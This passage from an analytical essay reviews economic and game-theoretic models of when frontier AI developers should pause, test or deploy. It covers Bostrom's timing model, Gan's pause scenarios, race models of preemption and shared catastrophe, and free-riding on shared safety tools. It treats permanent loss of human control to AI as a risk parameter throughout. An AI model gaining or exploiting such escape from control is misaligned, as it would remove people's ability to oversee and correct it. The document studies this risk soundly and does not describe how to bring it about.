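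The answer depends on whose survival μ describes. A government that sees a 1 per cent annual chance of its own destruction would accept a launch risk of up to 8.7 per cent. If a new safety technique cut the launch risk from 15 to 5 per cent, this government could therefore decide to launch, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people alive today. For them, the danger of waiting is death from any cause. Their average remaining life expectancy is about 40 years, so he assumes a constant death rate, m₀, of 2.5 per cent a year. In the model, better medicine after a successful launch lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, m₁, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the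 chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

When waiting is possible, the acceptable launch risk becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), almost the same formula as before. The table compares the two premises for an initial launch risk of 50 per cent.

| Launch risk removed by a year of safety work | Acceptable risk if the background danger is extinction at 0.1% a year | Wait | Acceptable risk in Bostrom's model | Wait |
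|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0% | 170 years | 69% | None |
| 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 0.14% | 8.4 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 0.04% | 3.1 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Other assumptions affect the wait less. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the wait in Bostrom's model from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

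However, the constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die when they are much older, so their death rate starts low and rises. At today's rate, the acceptable risk in the table's second row would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

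### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow again as they run out of easy problems. In one of his illustrative schedules, safety work removes risk at 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25 per cent for the next year, and at 5 per cent for the five years after that.

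A launch risk of 50 per cent would fall to 35 per cent in the first period and to 26 per cent by the end of the second. Another year of work would then remove only 1.3 percentage points. In the model, 2.5 per cent of the population would die during that year, and a launch would have saved about three quarters of them. The best pause therefore lasts about 16 months.

The same reasoning supports building the system quickly before pausing, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would normally take five years to build, and safety work during that time removes only 5 per cent of the risk a year, the best plan in the model is to build it at once and launch it 1.3 years from now.

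This advice depends on the guess that safety work will be much faster once the system exists. It also depends on building and keeping the system without a disaster, since in the model, AI itself poses a danger only at launch. One variant doubles the death rate during the pause, as might happen if less advanced AI made weapons easier to produce. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, that change shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

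With safety tests, the developer has no fixed launch date and instead launches if the results are good and otherwise keeps working. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests move the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after the system is ready and lower the expected risk from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another, they bring the launch forward by two years and raise the expected risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People do better on average in both cases because the developer can act on the results, so tests have no value if the developer would launch regardless.

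Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected mainly to its premise. One pointed out that the calculation leaves out things people want, such as for the world not to end. Another argued that the premise already determines the answer. By the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

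Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, but thinks it worth working out what each part of a mixed view implies. Another reader defended the premise by arguing that most people care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. The objector answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

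That answer is persuasive, and it limits how far the model can guide policy. In the second row of the table, the change of premise alone raises the acceptable risk about twentyfold. Someone who gives weight to both views would accept a risk between the two figures and wait longer than Bostrom's model recommends. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be best when they lower the risk of extinction. He also writes that the new analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

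### Danger from standing still and danger from advancing

Real development has many steps, and an accident could happen at any of them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from using a system of a given capability, so it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

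Slower development therefore adds state hazard, and it lowers step hazard only if researchers use the extra time to make systems safer. Suppose the state hazard is 0.02 a month and the steps to a given capability carry a total hazard of 0.3. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe if developers take 18 or 36 months to reach that capability.

| Remaining hazard removed by each month of safety research | Risk over 18 months | Risk over 36 months |
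|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 64% |
| 5% | 35% | 37% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |

Taking twice as long increases the risk in the first two rows, even though safety research in the second row removes 5 per cent of the remaining hazard every month. The extra time reduces the risk only in the last row.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026), examines the possibility in the first row. According to a summary by the economist Li Gan, the paper shows that faster technological development can lower total risk when stagnation is not safe. In an earlier version, which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner adds that richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth could then shorten a dangerous period in which people can already build catastrophic technologies but do not yet spend much on protection.

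Trammell and Aschenbrenner study only the speed of technology. Gan also lets developers change its direction by moving computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer. This matters because the case for speed weakens if a month of delay also produces a month of useful safety research.

### When a month pays

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, one of two papers in which Gan analyses the choice, follows a leading developer through a period of very fast progress. The period begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The hazard per month is

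λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and Ḟ is how fast capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard, both for today's systems and for more capable ones.

Suppose the developer pauses and then continues exactly as it would have done. Let m be the knowledge that safety research adds in a month, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of keeping the current system in use. A short pause reduces the total hazard, for each month it lasts, by

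v = m·A − w

An extra month of delay reduces risk when learning (m) times the remaining hazard (A) exceeds the current exposure (w). Early on, m·A is large because almost all the danger lies ahead, but w becomes large later, when the current system is already dangerous.

Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judges that the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. It judges that strict safety rules would lower that chance to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve it. On these assumptions, a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, so m is 0.086, though nobody has measured this quantity.

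A 75 per cent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and the first system's state hazard is only 0.00235 a month. A month of delay at the start therefore saves

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

In Gan's model, a full month's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. Gan set the productivity of research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40 per cent, so the result is not independent evidence that delay works.

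An extra month removes less risk as development proceeds, and after month 15.9 it adds risk. About two thirds of the total hazard is still ahead at that point, because the scenario puts most of the danger in the last three months. But the system already in use is by then about 35 times as dangerous as the first one, and keeping it in use for another month adds as much risk as a month of research removes.

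The benefit of pausing also depends on how the developer uses its computing power during the pause. If it moves the computing power for capability research to safety research, knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast. A month at the start then saves 0.255, and pausing pays until month 16.7. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers instead, learning continues at half its usual speed and pausing stops paying at month 14.8.

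Other forecasters put the danger much lower. Gan cites a 2022 estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The table applies Gan's formula to a one-month pause at the start, with the full-speed risk fixed at the figure in each heading while productivity varies.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's figure | Full-speed risk 75% | Full-speed risk 25% | Full-speed risk 5% |
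|---|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | 72.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Half | 73.6% | 24.1% | 4.8% |
| One tenth | 74.8% | 24.9% | 5.0% |
| Zero | 75.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |

An extra month early on still lowers the risk slightly when research is only a tenth as productive, because the first system in the scenario is almost harmless. The month would stop lowering the risk only if research were about a fiftieth as productive, or if that system were about 50 times as dangerous. It is therefore much more certain that the month lowers the risk than by how much, at least if the danger is mostly still to come.

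### Learning first and then resuming

A pause can achieve more when computing power keeps growing. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer's computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed half of it goes to capability research. A developer that waits a year has four times as much, so it can do the same capability research with one eighth of its computing power and use the rest for safety.

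In Gan's most cautious plan, the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research for 12 months and then resumes development at the original pace, so every new level of capability arrives exactly a year late. Gan requires the plan to keep the hazard below 0.0492 a month throughout. The plan also can't delay any advance by more than a year, because a rival might then overtake the developer.

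The plan meets both limits if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as in the scenario. At the scenario's productivity, the plan leaves a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed benchmark. At 69 per cent of that productivity, the plan's risk is 8 per cent. The risk at full speed would also rise if research were less productive, reaching 93.5 per cent at half the scenario's productivity.

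This safety requires customers to go without service until month 30 and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator knows that research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes, a plan with a smaller loss is enough. Under that plan, the developer learns for 7.5 months, customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value, and the risk is 8 per cent.

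No plan can meet both limits if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as in the scenario. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be about 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. At the scenario's productivity, and with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months altogether. That is 57 per cent of the 30 months the developer has, which are the original 18 plus 12 of delay.

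Delaying a pause so that researchers can study a better system helps only under fairly demanding conditions. Gan compared different start dates for a 12-month pause in which computing power moves from capability to safety research. In the basic scenario, pausing immediately is best and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. This remains the best choice even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of what researchers learn also becomes outdated during that time, the best start date moves to month 9.2, but the risk is then 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

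This result conflicts with Bostrom's advice to reach the dangerous capability quickly and pause there. Bostrom assumes that safety research is far more productive once the system exists, and gives little weight to the danger of having built it. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger has either passed or already caused the catastrophe by the time the final system exists. Gan also assumes that the danger ends at that point, for example because the final system helps to align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late is worth more than these figures suggest.

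### Spending on safety early

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks how much risk a developer can remove without slowing capability research. The extra computing power for safety would otherwise have served customers, who may lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

If the developer spreads the effort evenly, safety's share of computing power rises from 5 to about 15 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 58 per cent. Spending more of the effort early lowers the risk to 51 per cent for the same loss to customers. The best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and returns to 5 per cent when capability is halfway to its final level. At full speed, capability does not reach that point until month 15. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, a similar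 plan lowers it to 14 per cent.

Safety spending works better early because the knowledge it produces can then reduce the hazard over nearly the whole period. Customers also lose less when a given share of computing power goes to safety at the start, because the developer has less computing power and weaker models then. A month before the end, customers would get far more from the same share if it were used to serve them.

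For this result, Gan assumes that the danger ends with the period, that a given loss of service matters equally whenever it happens, and that safety research depends on its share of computing power, not the amount. If research used growing computing power as effectively as customers do, that growth would no longer favour early spending.

The order could also reverse if safety research became more productive fast enough. In Gan's model, its productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 per cent a month. If productivity rises in step with capability, it would have to more than triple over the whole period. AI that does safety research well might achieve this, although current agents succeed mainly on problems that people have already defined. A funder who wants to wait for better AI therefore needs to expect the research to become much better, not just cheaper.

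Slowing capability research can add to the gain from safety research. If the developer takes one percentage point of computing power from capability research instead of from customers, the final system arrives about three days later. Each unit of extra safety research then removes 25 per cent more hazard, because knowledge has more time to accumulate. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about 16 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, because the longer exposure to existing systems then adds more hazard than the extra learning removes.

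### The number nobody has measured

A limit on monthly hazard can increase total risk when safety research is weak. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a developer that slows down just enough to stay below such a limit. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the scenario, the developer falls 52 months behind. Its hazard is lower each month but lasts much longer, and the total risk ends up 20 percentage points higher than at full speed. Under the same assumptions, a fixed 12-month pause early in the period, with computing power moved to safety research, lowers the risk by about 20 points. A regulator who doubts that safety research works well should therefore prefer a fixed-length pause to an open-ended slowdown.

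If research produces no knowledge, a permanent cut in capability research raises the risk by 5.4 points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer returns with more computing power and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that advancing twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If sudden progress is more dangerous than that, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn it might be, the faster progress after the pause could increase the risk.

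Researchers can count published methods and compare scores on tests for deception, but they do not know how to use either to estimate the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, better evidence would reduce how much customers have to give up. A regulator who can rule out only a productivity below 69 per cent of the assumed figure must ask them to give up 13 per cent of five years' services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed figure, 4.1 per cent would be enough to meet the same limits.

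## Why competing developers deploy before they would choose to

In Gan's scenario, a leading developer can delay by a year before a rival might overtake it. A developer whose competitor could release a similar model within weeks can't wait nearly as long. If it waits, it may lose its customers, a loss that the calculations for a single developer didn't include.

### Two developers and one market

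Suppose a developer has a new model ready. If the model fails badly after release, the failure will cost the developer $1 billion in compensation and lost business. The chance of such a failure is 20 per cent if the developer releases the model today and 5 per cent if it tests for another six months. The market is worth $500 million in profit today and $450 million after the delay.

A developer without rivals expects to make $300 million by releasing now and $400 million by waiting, so it waits. Suppose a second developer has an equally good model. If both release at the same time, they split the market equally. If one releases now and the other in six months, the early one earns $400 million and the late one $90 million, before the cost of any failure. The table shows a developer's expected earnings in millions of dollars.

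| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 50 | 200 |
| Wait six months | 40 | 175 |

Each developer expects to earn more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release now and expect $50 million each, when they could have expected $175 million each if both had waited. Rivalry alone causes the early release, because neither developer has misjudged the danger and each pays in full for its own failures. Any harm to the public would be in addition to the developers' losses.

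Economists call this preemption, which means moving early because a rival would otherwise take the prize. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that when two firms are free to adopt a technology at any date, each wants to move just before the other as long as leading is worth more than following. The first firm therefore moves so early that leading is worth no more than following.

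In the example, releasing after a rival is worth $40 million. If the developers could have released their models even earlier in testing, the first release would have come as soon as the risk of failure fell to 36 per cent, because releasing first at that risk is also worth $40 million. A developer without rivals would have kept testing until the risk was 5 per cent.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that firms can wait together if moving first gains them little. Suppose the early developer earned only $350 million and the other figures stayed the same. Releasing while the other developer waited would then pay $150 million, less than the $175 million from waiting together. But each developer would still release at once if it expected the other to, so the outcome would depend on their expectations of each other.

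### When rivals still hold back

Under the earlier formula, a single firm should wait until a project is worth twice its cost if volatility is similar to the stock market's. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) shows that competition removes most of this margin. Firms that fear losing the opportunity invest when the project is worth barely more than it costs.

Uncertainty can sometimes lead even rivals to wait. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000; final version published 2002) models two firms that can each start research towards a patent only one of them can win. The patent's value fluctuates randomly, and a firm that has started research has a constant chance of making the discovery each year.

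A firm that starts first gains a lead, but it also makes its rival start sooner, because a rival that keeps waiting may lose the patent. A firm may therefore delay to avoid setting off a race. Weeds compares this to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

The table uses Weeds's formulas to show how valuable the patent must be, as a multiple of the cost of research, before each firm starts. The two cases are illustrative and assume an interest rate of 4 per cent and no expected growth in the patent's value.

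| | Discovery hazard 0.20 a year, volatility 20% | Discovery hazard 0.04 a year, volatility 40% |
|---|---|---|
| A firm with no rival | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| First of two rivals, if they preempt | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Second of two rivals, if they preempt | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| Two rivals that wait together | Not stable | 11.2 |

When research is fast and uncertainty is moderate, the first rival starts once the patent is worth 1.26 times the cost, just above the 1.2 at which a firm with no rival would break even. When research is slow and uncertainty is high, both firms can wait, starting even later than a single firm would. Preemption is still possible, but Weeds expects the firms to settle on joint delay because both do better.

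Frontier AI resembles the case of fast research if a few months' lead brings a lasting advantage. If customers switch easily to whichever model is newest, a head start is worth less and developers can wait longer before deploying.

### A catastrophe that strikes everyone

In these models a firm that moves too early harms only itself, but an AI catastrophe could also destroy the rival that held back. Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared danger like this does not deter any firm from moving early, however large the danger is.

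Two players, which may be states or companies, are racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a sunk cost I. With probability π the system is aligned and produces a prize V, of which the second player gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Leading and following are then worth

L = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

F = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)·D, is the same in both lines and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better whenever

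V > I/[(1 − 2S)·π]

Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and the winner takes the whole $100 billion prize. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, and a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $130 billion and the follower $200 billion, so leading is better by $70 billion. If the catastrophe cost each player $2 trillion, the expected losses would be $330 billion and $400 billion, and leading would still be better by $70 billion.

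A player with no rival would deploy only if the prize exceeded $262.5 billion, but in the race each player deploys once the prize exceeds $12.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". The region widens as D, the size of the catastrophe, grows, because only the upper limit rises with D.

The algebra is correct for a winner-take-all race. If the second player gets a share, Tan's condition for the region to exist is wrong. The correct condition is D > S·I/[(1 − π)(1 − 2S)], which is easily met if the catastrophe is large, unless the players share the prize almost equally. The proof that the region widens also contains a sign error, but the conclusion is still correct.

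The threshold for deployment rises if catastrophe becomes more likely, but not if it becomes more harmful. If the chance of alignment fell from 80 to 10 per cent, players would deploy only for a prize above $100 billion instead of $12.5 billion. They would need the larger prize because a misaligned system wins them nothing, and they would still ignore the harm it does.

### What the cancellation depends on

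The formula for F assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys on the same day with the same risk, so one player's restraint cannot prevent or postpone the catastrophe. Tan models the race in continuous time, but the result comes from comparing two payoffs at a single date, and that comparison omits the possibility that both players wait.

To include it, let q be the chance that the rival deploys now even if the player holds back. If both wait, more safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from p₀ to p₁. Let G₀ be the player's expected gain from deploying now, before counting any catastrophe, and G₁ its expected gain if both wait. Deploying now is then better than waiting by

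G₀ − (1 − q)·[G₁ + (p₀ − p₁)·D]

The size of the catastrophe affects a developer's choice between deploying and waiting unless the rival is certain to deploy (q = 1) or waiting does not make the system safer (p₀ = p₁).

In the example, G₀ is $70 billion. Suppose a delay would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent and each player would then have an even chance of winning the prize, so that G₁ is $40 billion. If a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, waiting is better when the chance that the rival also waits is above 50 per cent. If it would cost each player $10 trillion, a 7 per cent chance is enough. Greater danger therefore does deter a player that thinks its rival might wait.

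Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a developer or state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, q depends partly on the player's own conduct, and racing helps create the conditions that seem to justify it.

A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a player puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70, deploying first appears to cut its expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe by $100 billion. That is more than the $10 billion cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Both players may reason this way, although at least one of them must be wrong about whose system is safer.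 A larger potential catastrophe strengthens this reason to deploy first.

Tan proposes two remedies. First, a regulator could make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. For players to deploy only when it serves their joint interest, the deposit would have to be twice what the catastrophe would cost one of them, or $2 trillion in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but smaller deposits would still help. A deposit of $100 billion would raise the prize at which players deploy from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion. The second remedy is for the players to agree to share the prize, but in the example the loser would have to receive almost 49 per cent.

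### When danger makes rivals slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) reaches a different conclusion about danger. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, also advances, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. When the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk depends on how far ahead that firm is.

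At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. The threshold moves at a fraction g of full speed. If both firms slow to the threshold's pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still cuts into its profits at the full rate β. These two amounts divide the possible hazards into three ranges.

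Suppose α is 60 per cent a year, β is 40 per cent and the threshold moves at half of full speed. The table shows the equilibria, in which neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

| Effective hazard a year | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Race |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | Either race or keep to the safety threshold |
| Above 0.30 | Keep to the safety threshold |

In the middle range, both firms do better if both show restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 0.30, it is no longer stable for both to race. A firm slightly ahead gains by keeping to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because nobody is in danger until the rival catches up.

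The hazard in the table is a single number that stands for a changing one. If firms race, they move further and further ahead of the threshold, and the hazard may rise as they go. The effective hazard is the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much to a firm as a race under the changing rate. It is

λ_eff = 1/R − (r − α + β)

where r is the discount rate and R is the value of racing forever, divided by the firm's current yearly profit. In one of the authors' own examples the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle of the three ranges, and R is 0.345. Two firms that are level and keep to the threshold get 0.400 each. A firm slightly ahead that slows down for a rival that keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it races too.

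In this model, the leading firm may race forever instead of starting slowly if the safety threshold is far behind when the game begins, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

The illustrative hazard rates are also high. At 0.09 a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 59 per cent, yet both firms race because each counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the loss to society.

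Faster safety research lowers the danger directly and reduces the growth that firms give up by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold moved at three quarters of full speed, the limits in the table would fall from 0.10 to 0.05 and from 0.30 to 0.15. A funder that speeds up safety research could therefore make a joint slowdown acceptable to developers that would otherwise race.

### Why the two models disagree

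In Tan's model, holding back has no effect on the risk, because the rival deploys anyway and the game ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes both firms safer until its rival catches up, and the rival can see the slowdown and respond. Firms that slow down also keep earning profits from their existing systems, while the loser in Tan's model gets almost nothing.

The two papers also vary different quantities. Tan makes the catastrophe more damaging and holds its probability fixed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm always loses its future profits in a disaster, and the danger grows because disaster becomes more likely. Their opposing claims about whether greater danger deters players are therefore partly about different things, but they do conflict where a player could lower the risk by holding back.

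Tan's assumption fits AI developers best when several rivals are equally advanced and at least one will release its system regardless. Fudenberg and Koh's fits best when one firm is ahead, its rivals can see what it does, and everyone roughly agrees on the hazard. If two firms estimated the hazard at 0.05 and 0.20 in the example above, the more optimistic one would race even if the other promised restraint.

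### Models that nobody outside can see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in their model, where a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead before its rival notices.

In the example with limits of 0.10 and 0.30, a constant hazard of 0.11 a year supports restraint only if the lag before internal progress becomes public is no more than about four months. The maximum lag rises to about eight months at a hazard of 0.12 and 20 months at 0.15. Above 0.30, restraint is possible with any lag. Secrecy therefore undermines restraint most when the hazard is only just high enough to support it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, as METR has done, could shorten the lag.

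However, more openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race in which a firm that stops can never start again. In this race, the danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms stop.

If two competing developers can each see immediately what the other does, they stop in time. Each continues only while further development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than it raises the hazard, even if its rival had stopped. Beyond that point, a developer whose rival had stopped would want to stop too, so each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and follow.

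If firms are very slow to detect that a rival has stopped, neither can count on the other to follow in time. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain. But faster detection can also discourage stopping when each firm suspects that the other might never stop, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's decision may prefer to keep going until it sees the rival stop. With moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped early. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

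### The number of developers and what they can spend

Firms in these models choose when or how fast to move. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk that AGI will be catastrophic but delays its arrival.

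When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, much as Tan does, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

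Limits on computing power delay AGI, but their effect on its safety depends on the number of firms in the race. Below the critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI and spend part of any extra resources on safety to protect that gain, so a limit reduces their safety spending.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 80 for speed and 20 for safety. If a regulator cuts the total to 85 and the developer keeps 75 for speed to stay competitive, only 10 units remain for safety. But when the number of firms exceeds a critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so a limit helps. A regulator would therefore need to know whether there are more firms than the critical number. That number depends on the value of winning and the harm from failure, and nobody can measure either well.

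In the model, a firm also has a reason to commit to going slowly and spending more on safety. If the commitment is credible, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. Tan assumes instead that the rival will deploy whatever the other player does. Mergers between developers would also reduce the pressure to deploy early, but the remaining firms would have more power over their customers.

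### What developers have done

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that competition changes behaviour. Participants' choices depended on what their opponent did, who was ahead and how the first round had gone. Those who fell behind tended to choose the unsafe option. However, these analyses were not planned in advance, and the races were short. An unsafe choice also endangered only the person who made it, so the experiment does not test whether people ignore the risk of a shared catastrophe.

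Some decisions by AI companies look like preemption. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months.

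OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This could also explain the shorter testing, since better tools can save time without making the tests worse. A developer that releases small improvements often may also need less time to test each one than it needed for a large advance. Preemption would be a better explanation if testing became shorter just when a rival was about to release a model, or if testers had to skip checks they considered necessary.

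OpenAI's revised safety framework, published the same month, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to establish that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning resembles Tan's, in that a company's restraint achieves less once another developer has created the danger.

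Competing developers have also delayed releases. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model until August, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were released. A delay of a few weeks is weak evidence of restraint, but it shows that competition had not removed all the value of waiting before an irreversible decision.

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. By September, Amodei was publicly calling for a slower pace, and the heads of several rival companies had voiced support.

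Such statements fit more than one of these explanations. In the middle range of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, developers would slow down if their rivals did, so they mainly need assurance about one another. In the two-firm example at the start, developers would also welcome a joint delay, but each would gain by breaking it, so they would need a penalty as well. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that a company may ask for common rules because the rules would relieve it of the pressure to keep up. A developer's behavior when it has a clear lead would be more informative than its statements. If it then tests for longer, fear of rivals was probably shortening its tests before. If it releases just as quickly, the cause is more likely to be cheaper testing, impatient investors or a low estimate of the danger.

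## Why shared safety tools and standards are built late

Rivalry can make developers release models too early, but it gives them little reason to hurry to build safety tools and standards that their rivals could also use. A developer that builds a test suite or drafts a technical standard bears the whole cost, while every other developer can use the result. Each developer therefore gains by free-riding, which means letting others pay for something it will benefit from anyway. When costs are falling quickly, free-riding delays shared tools and standards.

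### How late a single builder starts

A developer that buys a tool for its own use should pay as soon as b ≥ (r + c)·I, where b is the harm the tool prevents each year, I is its price, r is the interest rate and c is the rate at which the price falls. Suppose now that N developers would benefit equally from one shared tool. Together they should build it as soon as

N·b ≥ (r + c)·I

A developer that counts only its own benefit waits until b alone is that large. On the best date for everyone, the ratio of b to I is only 1/N of the value at which this developer will build. If the harm grows at a rate g while the price falls at the rate c, the ratio rises at the rate c + g. The developer therefore builds later than is best for all by

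ln N/(c + g)

years.

Suppose a shared test suite costs $20 million today, its price halves every year, and it would prevent $3 million of harm a year for each of five developers. With interest at 5 per cent, r + c is 0.74. The five should build at once, because their joint benefit of $15 million a year just exceeds the rule's threshold of $14.9 million. A developer acting alone would wait 2.3 years, until the price had fallen to about $4 million. In present value, that delay saves the builder about $16 million but costs the five about $33 million in lost protection.

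If the harm doubles every year while the price halves, the delay is only half as long, about 1.2 years. But by the date the developer chooses, the yearly harm has grown to √5 (about 2.2) times its level on the best date. The table shows the delay in years for a price that halves every year.

| Developers that benefit equally | Harm constant | Harm doubles every two years | Harm doubles every year |
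|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

If the price and the harm both stayed the same, c + g would be zero, and a developer that did not find the tool worth buying today never would. With technical progress, the developer goes without protection only until the tool becomes worth buying.

Harm to the public lengthens the delay. If each of the five developers counts only a fifth of the harm its own models cause, the builder counts 1/25 of the total. With constant harm, the delay doubles to 4.6 years.

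The formula also assumes that the builder knows nobody else will pay. If all five developers are alike, each would rather another paid, even once the tool is worth buying for any one of them. Economists call this a war of attrition. In the constant-harm example, if each developer holds out for a random time, chosen so that paying and waiting are equally attractive to the others, there is a 50% chance that the test suite still doesn't exist 1.3 years after it becomes worth buying.

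### Waiting for someone else to try

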